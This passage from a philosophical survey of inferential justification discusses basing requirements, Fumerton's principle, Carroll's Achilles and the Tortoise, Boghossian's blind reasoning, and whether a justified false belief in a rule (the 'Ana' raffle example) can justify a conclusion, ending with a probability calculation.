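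The rule could instead be part of the basis without being a premise. On the standard conception that Malmgren describes, an inferential justification consists of propositions and one or more inference rules. Lacy has the same propositions as Ponens but uses a different rule, so he hasn't used everything that justifies his conclusion. This avoids the regress because he only has to follow the rule, not believe it. But following a rule is not much like believing something because of a premise, and in Malmgren's summary a person bases her conclusion on her beliefs in the propositions. The reply therefore seems to require more than basing in the ordinary sense.

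Demircioglu thinks the usual account always required a justified belief to be *properly* based on what justifies it. He distinguishes psychological basing, in which someone uses a reason in some way, from epistemic basing, in which she uses it in an epistemically adequate way. He doubts that any philosopher thought psychological basing was enough. Firth, in his original account of the two kinds of justification, wrote that a person must arrive at a belief in a way that appropriately corresponds to the evidential relationships that support it. Lacy's way of arriving at his belief doesn't correspond to the support his premises provide.

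Jonathan Kvanvig sometimes includes the word "properly", but Turri complains that he never explains it. Volpe accepts a similar amendment and argues that propositional justification can still be the more basic kind. But he sees that it is hard to say what Lacy does wrong. Lacy's beliefs are consistent, and he believes exactly what rationality requires of someone who believes his premises, so the fault must lie in how he reached his conclusion. A defender of the amended account has to say which ways of reaching a conclusion are proper, and can't just say they are the ones that produce justified beliefs.

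Using a good rule may not be enough either. Silva and Oliveira describe Miss Stubborn, who reasons about Mansour just as Miss Proper does, but only after Sherlock Holmes has told her that the evidence doesn't make Mansour's guilt likely. Holmes is wrong, but she ignores him even though she admits she has every reason to trust him over herself. Her belief seems unjustified. If so, misleading evidence about what one's premises support can make a belief unjustified even when the reasoning is good. This doesn't settle whether such evidence can also make up for bad reasoning, as textbook Ana would need it to.

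Demircioglu's other reply is that Lacy may not have propositional justification. If having it means being in a position to believe something justifiably, then a person needs the ability to get from her reasons to the conclusion, and Turri doesn't say whether Lacy has this ability. But if we suppose that Lacy is able to use modus ponens and didn't use it this time, the counterexample still works.

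### Explaining propositional justification by doxastic justification

In 1979, Alvin Goldman reversed the order of explanation by defining propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification. He called doxastic justification "ex post" and propositional justification "ex ante." On his theory, a belief is ex post justified when it results from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. A person is ex ante justified in believing something if and only if she has a reliable process available that, if applied to her present state of mind, would soon produce an ex post justified belief in it.

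Goldman's theory easily handles Lacy's case. His belief is not ex post justified, since a rule that licenses every conclusion is not reliable. He is ex ante justified in believing the conclusion if he could have used modus ponens.

Ana's original inference does badly by the same standard. Her rule gives the right answer for only half of the tickets it applies to, and no reliable process would take her from the report alone to her conclusion. But we could describe textbook Ana's process more broadly, as applying what reputable textbooks teach, and that process probably does produce mostly true beliefs. Whether her conclusion is justified on Goldman's theory depends on which description counts.

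Turri also explains propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification, but without requiring reliability. He proposes that when someone has propositional justification to believe something, she has it because there is at least one way she could come to believe it that would make her belief doxastically justified. He doesn't claim the converse, that having such a way is enough for propositional justification. For example, suppose a logic student could prove one of De Morgan's laws but hasn't done so yet. The student could come to believe justifiably that he has proved it, by proving it and then noticing that he has. But he has no justification for believing this beforehand.

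Ron is a harder case for Turri. He knows that invading Iran would be catastrophically stupid, and that if it would be, the United States ought not to do it. But he has listened to so much right-wing talk radio that he can't believe of any country that the United States ought not to invade it. He therefore seems to have justification for a conclusion he can't reach. Turri suggests that in such cases we consider what a normal adult could competently do with Ron's reasons. For an exceptional logician, however, he thinks we consider what that logician could do, because otherwise nobody could have justification for believing a theorem that is too hard for most people. The usual account doesn't need this adjustment for Ron, because it allows him to have good enough reasons whether or not he can use them.

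Silva and Oliveira report a different argument for Goldman's order, from Hilary Kornblith. Psychological research shows that people's reasoning from experience does not follow the probability calculus, or any other system that philosophers would accept as a standard of good evidence. If doxastic justification requires basing beliefs on reasons that meet such a standard, very few of the beliefs we form in this way are justified. Goldman's order avoids this result, but it has the drawback that how well the evidence supports a conclusion is no longer central to whether a belief is justified.

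Demircioglu argues that the usual account and Turri's proposal can both be true. He compares them to the claims that a glass shatters when struck because it is fragile, and that it is fragile because it has a disposition to shatter when struck. He is right that the two principles, as Turri states them, don't contradict each other. But a philosopher who thinks doxastic justification consists in propositional justification plus basing can't also define propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification without going in a circle.

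### Whether a justified belief needs a good basis

On all the accounts so far, Miss Not's belief is unjustified because she holds it for a bad reason. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz use the requirement that justified beliefs be held for good reasons against coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. They object that people don't base their beliefs on how well they fit together, so on the coherentist view nobody would have doxastically justified beliefs. Gibbs (2019), in *Basing for the Bayesian*, raises the same problem for Bayesians, who think that degrees of confidence should obey the laws of probability, and tries to solve it with a different theory of basing.

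In *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, Silva asks instead why we should accept the requirement. He assumes, as many epistemologists do, that a justified belief is a permissible one, and he compares beliefs with actions. Suppose Sam saves a child from certain death only because the child's survival will make someone else suffer. Saving the child was still permissible, though Sam and his reason deserve criticism. Silva suggests that Miss Not's belief could likewise be justified although she deserves no credit for holding it, just as an archer who aims at a passing bird and hits the bullseye deserves no credit for the shot.

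An obvious objection is that Miss Not doesn't *know* that Mansour is guilty. Her belief is true, so it is natural to think she lacks justification. Silva agrees that she lacks knowledge, but thinks that knowledge may have its own basing requirement. Or knowledge may require that one could not easily have been mistaken, and people who judge guilt by suspicious looks could easily be mistaken.

*Non-Agential Permissibility in Epistemology* (Oliveira 2015), the main reply to Silva, argues against the comparison with actions. We have voluntary control over our actions, so calling one permissible means that it violates no requirement on what we choose. We don't choose our beliefs in this way. According to Oliveira, a permissible belief is one that meets an ideal, in the sense that a clock ought to strike on the hour. Believing the right thing for the right reason, he says, is closer to the ideal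 than merely believing the right thing. He adds that praise and blame make sense only where there are choices, so Silva can't use them to explain what is wrong with Miss Not's belief.

Silva (2019), in *Response to Oliveira on Doxastic Justification and the Basing Relation*, answers that many philosophers think people can be responsible for their beliefs without controlling them the way they control their arms. He also argues that the problem returns even if we speak only of ideals, since it may be good that someone has a certain belief but less good that she has it for the reason she does. This second answer seems right. Even if believing for the right reason is better, it doesn't follow that a belief held for the wrong reason isn't justified, so Oliveira needs to show that justification requires believing for the right reason.

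Silva claimed only to have shown that the requirement has little support independent of particular theories of justification, not to have refuted it. He also suggests that "doxastic justification" is ambiguous. It can mean that a belief is a justified one to have, or that the person arrived at it by a justified procedure. A carefully chosen jury can follow a justified procedure and still reach an unjustified verdict, and the reverse can also happen. If Silva is right about the ambiguity, Miss Not's belief may be justified in the first sense but is unjustified in the second, and part of the disagreement is about which sense to call doxastic.

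### Which justification is missing

Lacy, Ana and Miss Not are examples of three ways a belief can go wrong. Lacy has good premises but uses a bad rule. Ana, in the original example, has an invalid argument, and we can suppose for now that her friend's report is her only reason. Miss Not has a good reason that she never uses. The table shows which kind of justification each lacks. Its last column is based on the assumption that having propositional justification for a belief and holding that belief are together enough for doxastic justification. Silva thinks one could defend this view but doesn't argue for it himself.

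| Case | Usual account | Usual account with proper basing | Goldman's theory | No basing requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good premises, bad rule (Lacy) | Neither | Doxastic | Doxastic, and also propositional if he has no reliable way to reach the conclusion | Neither |
| Invalid argument (Ana) | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Good reason never used (Miss Not) | Doxastic | Doxastic | Doxastic | Neither |

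Turri's proposal gives the same results as Goldman's theory, except that Lacy might keep his propositional justification even if he could not use modus ponens, because a normal adult could.

Ana lacks both kinds of justification on every account, so changing the rules about basing can't help her. Her belief in the rule can justify her conclusion only if it first gives her propositional justification, which the report doesn't provide. Suppose that belief can do this when she has learned the rule from the textbook, and that lucky-number Ana has read the same book. Lucky-number Ana would then, like Miss Not, have a good reason that she never used. Her conclusion would be doxastically justified if there is no basing requirement, and unjustified on the other three accounts.

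## Whether a reasoner must believe that the premises support the conclusion

Ana's friend's report is too weak to justify her conclusion by itself, so if she is justified, her linking belief must be part of what justifies her. Some philosophers think that linking beliefs help justify the conclusion in every inference, including the valid ones. In their view, nobody can gain a justified belief by inference without being justified in believing that the premises support the conclusion.

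### Fumerton's principle

The best-known version of this view is Richard Fumerton's principle of inferential justification. Under this principle, a person is justified in believing P on the basis of E only if she is justified in believing E and justified in believing that E makes P probable. Fumerton treats entailment as the upper limit of making probable, so the principle also covers deductive inferences. A 2004 version of the principle, which Chudnoff quotes in *Inferential Seemings*, also lets a person meet the second condition by being justified in believing that a correct epistemic rule permits the inference. Philosophers who accept the second condition are called inferential internalists.

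Fumerton, in *The Epistemic Role of Testimony*, introduces the second clause with two examples. An astrologer predicts people's futures from the positions of the planets and stars. A palm reader sees a long "life line" on someone's hand and concludes that the person will live a long time. Both may be right about their premises, but their conclusions seem unjustified because they have no good reason to think that planets or lines on the hand have anything to do with people's lives.

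Fumerton himself warns against relying too heavily on these examples. When people explain why they believe something, they usually mention only the most interesting part of their evidence. A man reporting a burglary to the police might cite his broken window and missing valuables, but he also relies on knowing that his friends don't break in to borrow things and that windows don't usually shatter by themselves. Similarly, an astrologer who concludes from the position of Jupiter that Susan will meet the love of her life also assumes that such positions are correlated with events in people's lives. If that assumption is an unstated premise, the first clause already explains what is wrong with his conclusion, since he isn't justified in believing all of his premises.

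Fumerton keeps the second clause because of cases where no premise is missing. He finds it obvious that someone who infers C from E without realizing that E entails C doesn't know C by inference. Paul Boghossian gives an example in his half of *Blind Reasoning*, a 2003 symposium with Williamson. Someone believes that *x*, *y*, *z* and *n* are positive whole numbers and that *n* is greater than 2, and she infers that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* is not equal to *zⁿ*. Her conclusion follows from her premise, but only because of Fermat's last theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove. If she knows nothing about the proof, her conclusion is clearly not justified.

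Huemer (2002), in *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*, rejects the second clause. He argues that it leads to skepticism about all inference, and that it seems plausible partly because people confuse different levels of justification. He proposes instead that E must in fact make P probable. This condition excludes the palm reader's inference, because a long line on someone's hand doesn't make a long life probable, whatever the palm reader thinks, but it allows the Fermat example, where the premise makes the conclusion certain. Since Huemer's condition is only necessary, he can add another to exclude that example, but inferential internalists will suspect that the added condition will have to resemble theirs.

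If textbook Ana is justified in believing the rule, she meets both of Fumerton's clauses. But she doesn't meet Huemer's condition if the report is her only premise, because her conclusion has a probability of 1/2 given the report.

Fumerton's principle doesn't imply that her conclusion is justified, though. The principle gives a necessary condition for a justified inference, and meeting that condition may not be enough. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still think that a false linking belief never justifies anything.

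### Cling's parity argument

Andrew Cling has an argument for the second clause that doesn't depend on examples like the astrologer. *On Justified Belief In The Link Of An Argument* (2006) sets it out and criticizes it. Cling starts from the claim that an argument can justify its conclusion for someone only if she justifiably believes its premises. He then compares two arguments:

1. P, so C.
2. P, and if P then C, so C.

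Suppose again that Ana's friend tells her that the square of her number is divisible by 144, which entails her conclusion. This time, her belief that if the square is divisible by 144, then the number is divisible by 12 is just a guess. If she uses argument 1, her only premise is her friend's report, which she justifiably believes. If she uses argument 2, her guess is also a premise, so the argument can't justify her conclusion. Argument 1 might still justify it, unless a justified inference requires a justified linking belief. But Ana relies on the same guess in both arguments, and the only difference is whether she counts it as a premise. Cling thinks it would be arbitrary to treat the arguments differently, so he concludes that argument 1 also requires a justified belief that if P, then C.

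He adds that Ana might have an excellent reason to accept the link in argument 2, which is that if P is true, and C is true if P is, then C is true. Without the requirement, she could get a justified belief by relying on a link she has no reason to accept, but not by relying on this one, so she would be worse off for making more of her assumptions explicit.

*On Justified Belief In The Link Of An Argument* replies that a premise is something a person believes, while an inference is something she does. Someone who learns that P may infer C directly, without believing that if P, then C. If she used argument 2, she would need an extra belief, and it isn't arbitrary to require that this belief be justified.

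This is a good reply for people who don't have the linking belief, but Ana has it and relies on it in both arguments. Her case suggests that if someone relies on a linking belief, that belief must be justified. This requirement is weaker than Cling's because it doesn't imply that everyone who makes a justified inference has a linking belief.

William Alston thought that many people who make justified inferences have no linking belief, that is, no belief that their premises support their conclusion. Animals and very young children seem to make inferences without the concepts that a linking belief requires. They are also a problem for doxastic theories of basing. An adult may never have considered whether her local newspaper is reliable, but she can surely still learn from it what has happened in her town. Robert Audi makes a related point about someone who sees trees swaying and believes that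 it is windy. We can write down an argument that shows how one belief supports the other, but she didn't have to recite it to herself or think about the connection.

In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite agrees that dogs and two-year-olds can't meet the requirement, but he sees no reason to think that they can have every kind of justification that adults can. Adults can examine their reasons and change their minds, so we can hold them responsible for what they believe. Leite imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles because it is full of holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. Asked whether these are good reasons to think that a lawn has moles, the man says he has no idea. It is hard to imagine a competent adult seriously saying this. But the example may show only that people who *offer* a reason are committed to its being a good one. If asked, the woman who saw the trees would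 also say that swaying trees are a sign of wind, but it doesn't follow that she already believed this when she looked out of the window.

Alston also had an explanation of why the requirement is tempting. Being justified in believing C on the basis of P is different from being justified in believing *that one is justified* in believing C on the basis of P. The second requires a view about whether P supports C, and people who don't distinguish the two will think that the first does too. This is the sort of confusion of levels that Huemer has in mind. But it only explains how people might accept the requirement by mistake, and Cling's argument doesn't seem to rest on that confusion.

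*On Justified Belief In The Link Of An Argument* raises another objection, about arguments from analogy or from a theory's simplicity. Philosophers disagree about why such arguments support their conclusions, so if a reasoner needs a justified belief that the premises support the conclusion, perhaps nobody is justified in using them. An inferential internalist can answer that people may be justified in believing that simplicity is evidence of truth without knowing why. But a critic might reasonably ask what justifies that belief, especially in a young science, where a theory may look simpler only because so little is known.

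### Achilles and the Tortoise

The most famous objection to requiring linking beliefs comes from a dialogue of 1895, Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of the first proof in Euclid's geometry. In slightly simpler words, it is:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
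- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then describes two readers who don't yet have to accept Z. The first accepts that Z is true if A and B are, but doesn't accept A and B. The second accepts A and B, but doesn't accept that Z is true if they are. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and force him by logic to accept Z.

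Achilles asks him to accept the missing claim:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise is happy to accept C once Achilles has written it in his notebook with A and B. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another conditional. Someone could accept A, B and C without seeing that it was true, and would then not have to accept Z. So Achilles asks him to accept that one too:

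- D: If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D, and asks what would happen if he still refused to accept Z. Achilles says that logic would force him to, since he has accepted A, B, C and D. The Tortoise tells him to write that down as well:

- E: If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

Months later the two are still there. The Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps, and says there are several million to come.

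Achilles never finishes because he accepts a bad rule. Under this rule, nobody has to accept a conclusion until she has accepted, as a further premise, that her premises so far imply it. But adding a premise makes a longer argument, and the rule then requires a conditional about that argument. If the premises are A, B and *n* conditionals, the next conditional is that if all *n* + 2 of them are true, then Z is true. There is always another conditional to add, so no one could ever reach a conclusion.

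None of these conditionals improves the argument, since A and B already entail Z. Ana's rule is different, because her friend's original report entails her conclusion only when combined with the rule. Carroll's dialogue is therefore compatible with her rule being a premise. It shows that she can't turn every link into a premise and at some point has to draw her conclusion from the premises she has.

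Cling thinks that the Tortoise's point is about acceptance, not justification. No argument can make someone accept a conclusion if she refuses to accept that it follows, but this doesn't show that an inference can be justified without a justified belief that the premises support the conclusion. *On Justified Belief In The Link Of An Argument* replies that the dialogue might also raise a problem about justification.

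In 1984, James Van Cleve argued that requiring a reasoner to be justified in believing that her premises support her conclusion leads to a regress. Suppose someone justifiably believes P and infers Q, which P entails. If she also has to be justified in believing that P entails Q, it seems that she has to be justified in believing that Q is true if P is true and P entails Q, and so on. Leite replies that the regress starts only if the belief that P supports Q has to be a premise. Inferring Q from P because one recognizes that P supports Q is different from inferring Q from "P, and P supports Q". Under the requirement, a reasoner needs a belief about the longer argument only if she uses that argument. When someone sees litmus paper turn red and infers that a solution is acidic, she thinks that the color is good evidence of acid, but her premise is just that the paper turned red.

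This seems right, although it is hard to say what makes a belief a link rather than a premise. Leite admits that we can't tell them apart by their effects, because someone who gave up either belief would normally give up the conclusion too. He thinks we can rely on the distinction anyway, as a logic student does when she separates an argument's premises from the rules of inference in her homework.

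A regress could also start if linking beliefs have to be justified and people can justify them only by inference, because each of those inferences would then need its own justified linking belief. The usual conclusion is that a kind of direct rational insight must justify some linking beliefs. That may be plausible for logic, but not for the belief that dropping a pencil is good evidence that it will fall, because whether that belief is true depends on how the world works.

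Leite's solution is that a belief can depend on other beliefs for its justification without being based on any of them in particular. In his example, we infer that Xanthippe was born from the premises that she is human and that if she is human, she was born. We see at a glance that this argument is valid. We could defend that judgment by pointing to the argument's form or working through a truth table, but we didn't use either method to reach it, so we didn't make an inference that would need another linking belief. Even so, our judgment might be justified only because we have other beliefs that support it.

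Leite also asks a broader question, whether it is coherent to say that a person holds any belief responsibly only if she responsibly takes something else to support it. This seems to require either infinitely many beliefs or a web of beliefs that support each other. He argues that such a web is harmless as long as nobody reasons around it in a circle. But it is doubtful that people have all these beliefs, if having a belief means actually representing something as true. He concludes that the requirement is coherent, but that people meet it mainly through their abilities to recognize what bears on what and to respond appropriately. This is a large concession, because someone who sees the trees swaying and would stop believing in the wind if she noticed a person shaking the branches has the relevant ability. In ordinary cases, then, Leite may not disagree much with Audi. But he still holds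 that a responsible person's abilities must sometimes lead to conscious beliefs about her reasons.

### Blind reasoning

Boghossian accepts that justification has something to do with responsibility, but he thinks inferential internalism can't explain how the simplest deductive reasoning justifies anything. In his example, he learns from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. He sees from the calendar that today is the 20th and infers by modus ponens that she is playing today. The internalism he considers requires him to be able to know, by reflection alone, that his premises give him a good reason for his conclusion.

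Suppose the reasoner knows that every modus ponens inference is valid. To apply this to his inference about Argerich, he has to reason that the inference is an instance of modus ponens and is therefore valid. Boghossian argues that this reasoning also uses modus ponens. If so, the reasoner must already be able to use modus ponens justifiably, the ability his knowledge was supposed to explain.

Boghossian thinks that even if the reasoner could directly see that this particular inference is valid, he would have to use modus ponens again. He would have to reason that anyone who is justified in believing the premises of an inference, and who knows that it is valid, is justified in drawing its conclusion, and that he is therefore justified in drawing this one.

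Leite denies that the linking belief has to contribute through another inference. Someone who infers Q from P is thinking about whether Q is true, not about whether she is justified in believing it. She can take account of the fact that P supports Q without inferring anything from it. Crispin Wright similarly suggested that recognizing an inference as valid justifies the conclusion directly, rather than by adding information from which to infer something. Boghossian's argument shows that a linking belief can't always contribute through another inference. Leite's reply avoids that problem, but Leite says more about how the belief doesn't contribute than about how it does.

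Boghossian thinks the most basic deductive reasoning is "blind but blameless". It is blind because the person doesn't need a justified belief that her inference is valid, and blameless because she isn't being irresponsible. To explain this, he explores the idea that nobody can have the concept "if" without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. People then couldn't check the rule before using it, since they couldn't have thoughts involving "if" without already being disposed to use it.

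Williamson disagrees with Boghossian about this because he rejects the theory of concepts that Boghossian's view relies on. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch argue that facts about meaning or concepts can't be the fundamental explanation of why we are justified in using modus ponens. In *Reconsidering the Epistemology of Deductive-Inferential Validity*, Demont (2008) objects that being justified in using a rule is worthless unless one can also justify the claim that the inference is valid.

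Even if Boghossian is right, his account doesn't show that Ana is justified in the seeming version, where the rule just strikes her as obvious. Someone can understand "square" and "divisible" without being disposed to use her rule, so she could have checked it before using it.

### Inferring and inferring with justification

In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian assumed that we know what inferring is. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) asked what it is and proposed what he calls the taking condition. Under this condition, a person infers a conclusion from premises only if she takes them to support it and draws the conclusion because of this.

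The taking condition is a condition on inferring at all, whereas Fumerton's principle is a condition on inferring *with justification*. Suppose that one belief simply causes another in someone who has no view about whether the first supports the second. She isn't justified in the second belief by inference, according to Fumerton's principle, and she hasn't even made an inference, according to the taking condition. The taking condition also applies to bad inferences, so a person can meet it even if what she takes to be true about her premises is false or unjustified. Ana meets it in both the seeming version and the textbook version.

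Töndury (2007), in *The Justification of Deductive Inference and the Rationality of Believing*, points out that inferential internalism could come from either of two ideas. One is that premises don't give a person an adequate reason unless she justifiably accepts that they support the conclusion. The other is that she isn't responding to them as reasons unless she accepts, justifiably or not, that they support it. The second idea leads to Fumerton's principle only if we also assume that a person must be justified in accepting whatever she has to accept in order to infer. This assumption isn't obvious, because something can be necessary for reasoning without being part of what makes the reasoning good.

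Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends the taking condition by arguing that inferring is something people do. We can criticize someone who makes a bad inference as hasty or biased. Someone who misreads the emotion in a face makes a mistake more like an optical illusion, because she has no idea how she made the judgment. Some psychologists would call that judgment an unconscious inference, but Valaris thinks this hides an important difference between the two cases. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, develops a similar view of inference as an exercise of agency.

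Marcus argues in *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity* that the taking condition threatens to cause a regress even if what one takes to be true is never a premise. Suppose someone draws a conclusion because she appreciates that her premises support it. If she isn't to be moved blindly by this, it seems she must also appreciate that the premises, together with the fact that they support the conclusion, support the conclusion. The same reasoning applies to this further appreciation. Leite's distinction between links and premises doesn't solve this problem, because Marcus never assumes that the links are premises.

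Marcus proposes that in simple cases, someone who fully understands the premises and has them in mind together can already see that the conclusion must be true, so she doesn't need a separate thought that they support it. This proposal is harder to apply to Ana. Understanding her friend's report better would not lead her to her conclusion, and might well lead her to notice that 6 is a counterexample.

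### Awareness and higher-order evidence

Chris Tucker defends a position between Fumerton's and Huemer's. *Epistemic Justification and Higher-Order Requirements* (Graf 2025) describes it in a survey of such proposals. Tucker contrasts two people who both infer P from E, which supports it. Seer sees that E supports P, and Non-Seer doesn't. Only Seer's conclusion seems justified. Tucker concludes that a justified inference requires *awareness* that the premises support the conclusion, but he doesn't think this awareness has to be justified or even be a belief. A person can be aware that the premises support the conclusion because she believes they do, with or without justification, because it seems to her that they do, or because she is directly acquainted with the fact.

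In Tucker's usage, people can be aware only of what is true. Ana therefore can't be aware that her friend's report entails her conclusion, even in the textbook version, because the report doesn't entail it. A justified but false linking belief can meet Fumerton's second clause but not Tucker's requirement.

Michael Bergmann raises a dilemma for all requirements of this kind. If the linking belief doesn't have to be justified, an irrational or even insane one will do, and it is hard to see how such a belief could help justify anything. If it does have to be justified, and the same requirement applies to every belief, there is a regress. Exempting some beliefs would stop the regress, but Bergmann thinks this would be ad hoc.

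Tucker accepts that the awareness can be unjustified. He says its role is to connect the premises with the conclusion in the person's mind, not to make the conclusion more likely to be true. Most philosophers think that justification requires basing a belief on a reason, even though doing so doesn't make the belief more likely to be true either.

Valaris uses the example of Tom to argue against this. Tom irrationally believes that certain spots on a person's face are the mark of a demon, and that people with this mark soon die. He sees the spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a symptom of an advanced disease, so they are evidence that Bob will soon die, and they seem that way to Tom. But his conclusion isn't justified. Tucker could reply that awareness is only one of the things a justified inference needs. Tucker would then have to say what Tom lacks,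 and the obvious answer is a good reason to think that the spots are a sign of death.

Graf thinks a person's belief is justified only if she has enough evidence that her total evidence, on balance, supports it, and she properly bases the belief on this higher-order evidence. He applies this requirement to all beliefs, not just to inferences. In one example, Sandra has been blind from birth and has never heard of sight. She puts on a waistcoat that turns images from a camera into patterns on her skin, and after a few minutes she has something like a visual experience of a round object. Graf thinks she isn't yet justified in believing that there is a round object in front of her, because she has no evidence that experiences like this are reliable.

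Graf argues that his requirement isn't too demanding for animals, because a dog's past dealings with the world can be evidence for it even if it never thinks about them. He also thinks the requirement avoids the regress, since a person can have higher-order evidence without taking it to support anything. But he suggests that the dog's evidence may be an unconscious belief about how reliable its other beliefs are. If that belief has to be justified, Graf's requirement applies to it too, and the regress seems to return. If it doesn't, he needs an answer to Bergmann's objection that an irrational belief can't help. He also says that the person's belief must be *properly* based on the evidence, and Turri complained that Kvanvig never explained that word.

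Textbook Ana could meet Graf's requirement, since a reliable textbook is good evidence that her friend's report supports her conclusion. But Graf also keeps the ordinary requirement that her evidence must actually support what she believes. So whether her conclusion is justified still depends on whether the textbook, or her belief in the rule, can provide the support that the report lacks.

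## Whether a false belief in validity can supply the missing support

Besides her friend's report, textbook Ana has the rule itself, which she believes because a normally reliable book states it. The strongest argument that her conclusion is justified treats the rule as a second belief she can reason from:

1. Ana justifiably believes that the square of her number is divisible by 12.
2. She justifiably believes the rule that if the square of a whole number is divisible by 12, then so is the number.
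3. The report and the rule together entail that her number is divisible by 12.
4. Anyone who has justification for the premises of a simple valid argument has justification for its conclusion.
5. Ana bases her conclusion on both the report and the rule.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that Ana has propositional justification for her conclusion. On the usual account, premise 5 then makes her belief doxastically justified too. Premise 2 needs a separate defense, because some philosophers deny that anyone can be justified in a false belief about what follows from what. We can assume for now that premise 2 is true.

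Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since Ana's friend is reliable and has looked at the ticket. Premise 3 is true for two reasons, only one of which helps Ana. The unhelpful reason is that her rule could not have been true, because 6 could not have been divisible by 12. The report and the rule therefore can't both be true, so by the definition of validity used so far, any inference from them is valid, including one to the conclusion that Ana will win the raffle. This kind of validity doesn't help her, just as modus profusus didn't help Lacy.

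Ana's argument is also valid by its form, and this is what helps her. Its premises are that every number of a certain kind is divisible by 12 and that her number is of that kind, and its conclusion is that her number is divisible by 12. Any argument with this pattern is valid, whether or not its general premise is true. The report and the rule do not formally entail that she will win the raffle. Premises 3 and 4 should both be read as claims about this narrower kind of validity.

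### Justification from a false premise

The rule is false, so premise 4 has to hold for arguments with false premises, and it seems to. The physicist of the late 1700s who was justified in believing Newton's physics was surely also justified in believing the predictions he calculated from it, including those that later turned out to be slightly wrong.

Gettier needed false premises to pass on justification too, since in his examples someone deduces a true conclusion from a justified false belief. In a similar example from Keith Lehrer, a student sees his classmate Nogot driving a Ford and parking it in his garage, and Nogot says that the car is his. The student concludes that someone in the class owns a Ford. This is true, but only because another classmate, Havit, owns one. The student doesn't know that someone in the class owns a Ford, but he seems justified in believing it.

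A natural explanation is that nobody can get knowledge from a false ground. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* describes this idea as intuitive and able to handle Gettier's original cases, but not all Gettier cases, because some involve no false premise. Several philosophers also think the idea is wrong, because people sometimes get knowledge from false premises.

Ted Warfield gave the best-known example in 2005. He counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. There are actually 52 people, because one person changed seats and he counted them twice. He still seems to know that he has enough handouts. In an example by Peter Klein, which *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* discusses, Klein believes that his secretary told him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday, and infers that he has one. She actually told him on Thursday, but he still seems to know about the appointment.

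Critics agree that people in such cases can know their conclusions, but deny that the knowledge comes from the false premise. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Inferential Knowledge, Counter Closure, and Cognition*, argue that Warfield also tacitly believes that there are 53 people, give or take a few. On their view, he bases this belief on the fact that his count came to 53, and the belief gives him knowledge that he has enough handouts. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, propose instead that someone in Warfield's position relies on two truths about his own method: that his count came to 53, and that such counts are accurate to within about five.

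Ana's case differs from Warfield's in a way that matters for knowledge. The true claim closest to Warfield's belief about his audience still supports his conclusion, but the true rule closest to Ana's, the one in the manuscript, shows only that her number is divisible by 6. According to *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, Klein holds that a conclusion reached through a falsehood is justified in the way knowledge requires if the person's reasoning is close enough to a route that contains only truths. This might help Ana if she had concluded only that her number is even, because the correct rule implies that too, but it doesn't help with divisibility by 12. If her ticket is number 24, then like Lehrer's student she has a conclusion that is true and may be justified but isn't knowledge.

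The debate is about whether false premises can give knowledge, so it doesn't threaten premise 4 directly. But one of Hofmann and Kohl's arguments might. They think a false claim arguably can't be evidence, so someone who cites one is saying what led her to believe the conclusion, but not giving a good reason for it. If they are right, Ana's rule can't be part of her evidence, however good the textbook is.

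Ana's defender can answer by adapting their own account of Warfield's case. It is true that the textbook states the rule and that what such textbooks state is nearly always true. Together with the friend's report, these facts make it likely that Ana's number is divisible by 12. She would then have an inductively strong argument with no false premises instead of a valid argument with a false premise. Her conclusion could still be false, as with any inductive argument. So even if falsehoods can't be evidence, Ana may have propositional justification for her conclusion. She may not base her conclusion on facts about the textbook, however, since she may have forgotten where she learned the rule.

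### How risk accumulates

Suppose that Ana's evidence warrants a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.9 in her friend's report and 0.95 in the rule. Suppose also that the two are independent, which is reasonable because her friend's eyesight has nothing to do with the printing of the textbook. There are then three possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability | Chance that the number is divisible by 12 |
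|---|---|---|
| The report and the rule are both true | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 1 |
| The report is true and the rule is false | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 1/2 |
| The report is false | 0.1 | 0 |

The 1/2 in the second row is the support that the report provides by itself. The chance in the third row is 0 because every number divisible by 12 has a square divisible by 12, so if the square isn't, the number can't be either. The credence that Ana's evidence warrants in her conclusion is therefore

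0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.8775.

If she gives the rule no credence, her conclusion has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In general, if *r* is the credence that her evidence warrants in the rule, the probability is 0.45 × (1 + *r*). Her evidence for the rule supplies the missing support by almost doubling the probability of her conclusion, which goes from slightly less likely than not to quite likely.

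This calculation is irregular because the probability calculus gives every necessary falsehood a probability of 0. An ideally coherent person who knew the arithmetic would therefore give the rule no credence. The figure of 0.95 instead measures how far someone who hasn't found the mistake should trust what she read. If Ana must meet the ideal standard, she has no justification for believing the rule. That is a reason to reject premise 2, but not premise 4.

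Premise 4 is too strong as it stands. The conclusion, at 0.8775, is less probable than either premise. Suppose that people may believe something outright when their evidence warrants a credence of at least 0.9 in it. Ana may then believe the report and the rule, but not the conclusion she validly draws from them. Gettier's own principle avoids this problem because it concerns inferences from a single premise. To apply it to Ana, we would have to combine the report and the rule into one claim that she is justified in believing, but that claim has a probability of only 0.855.

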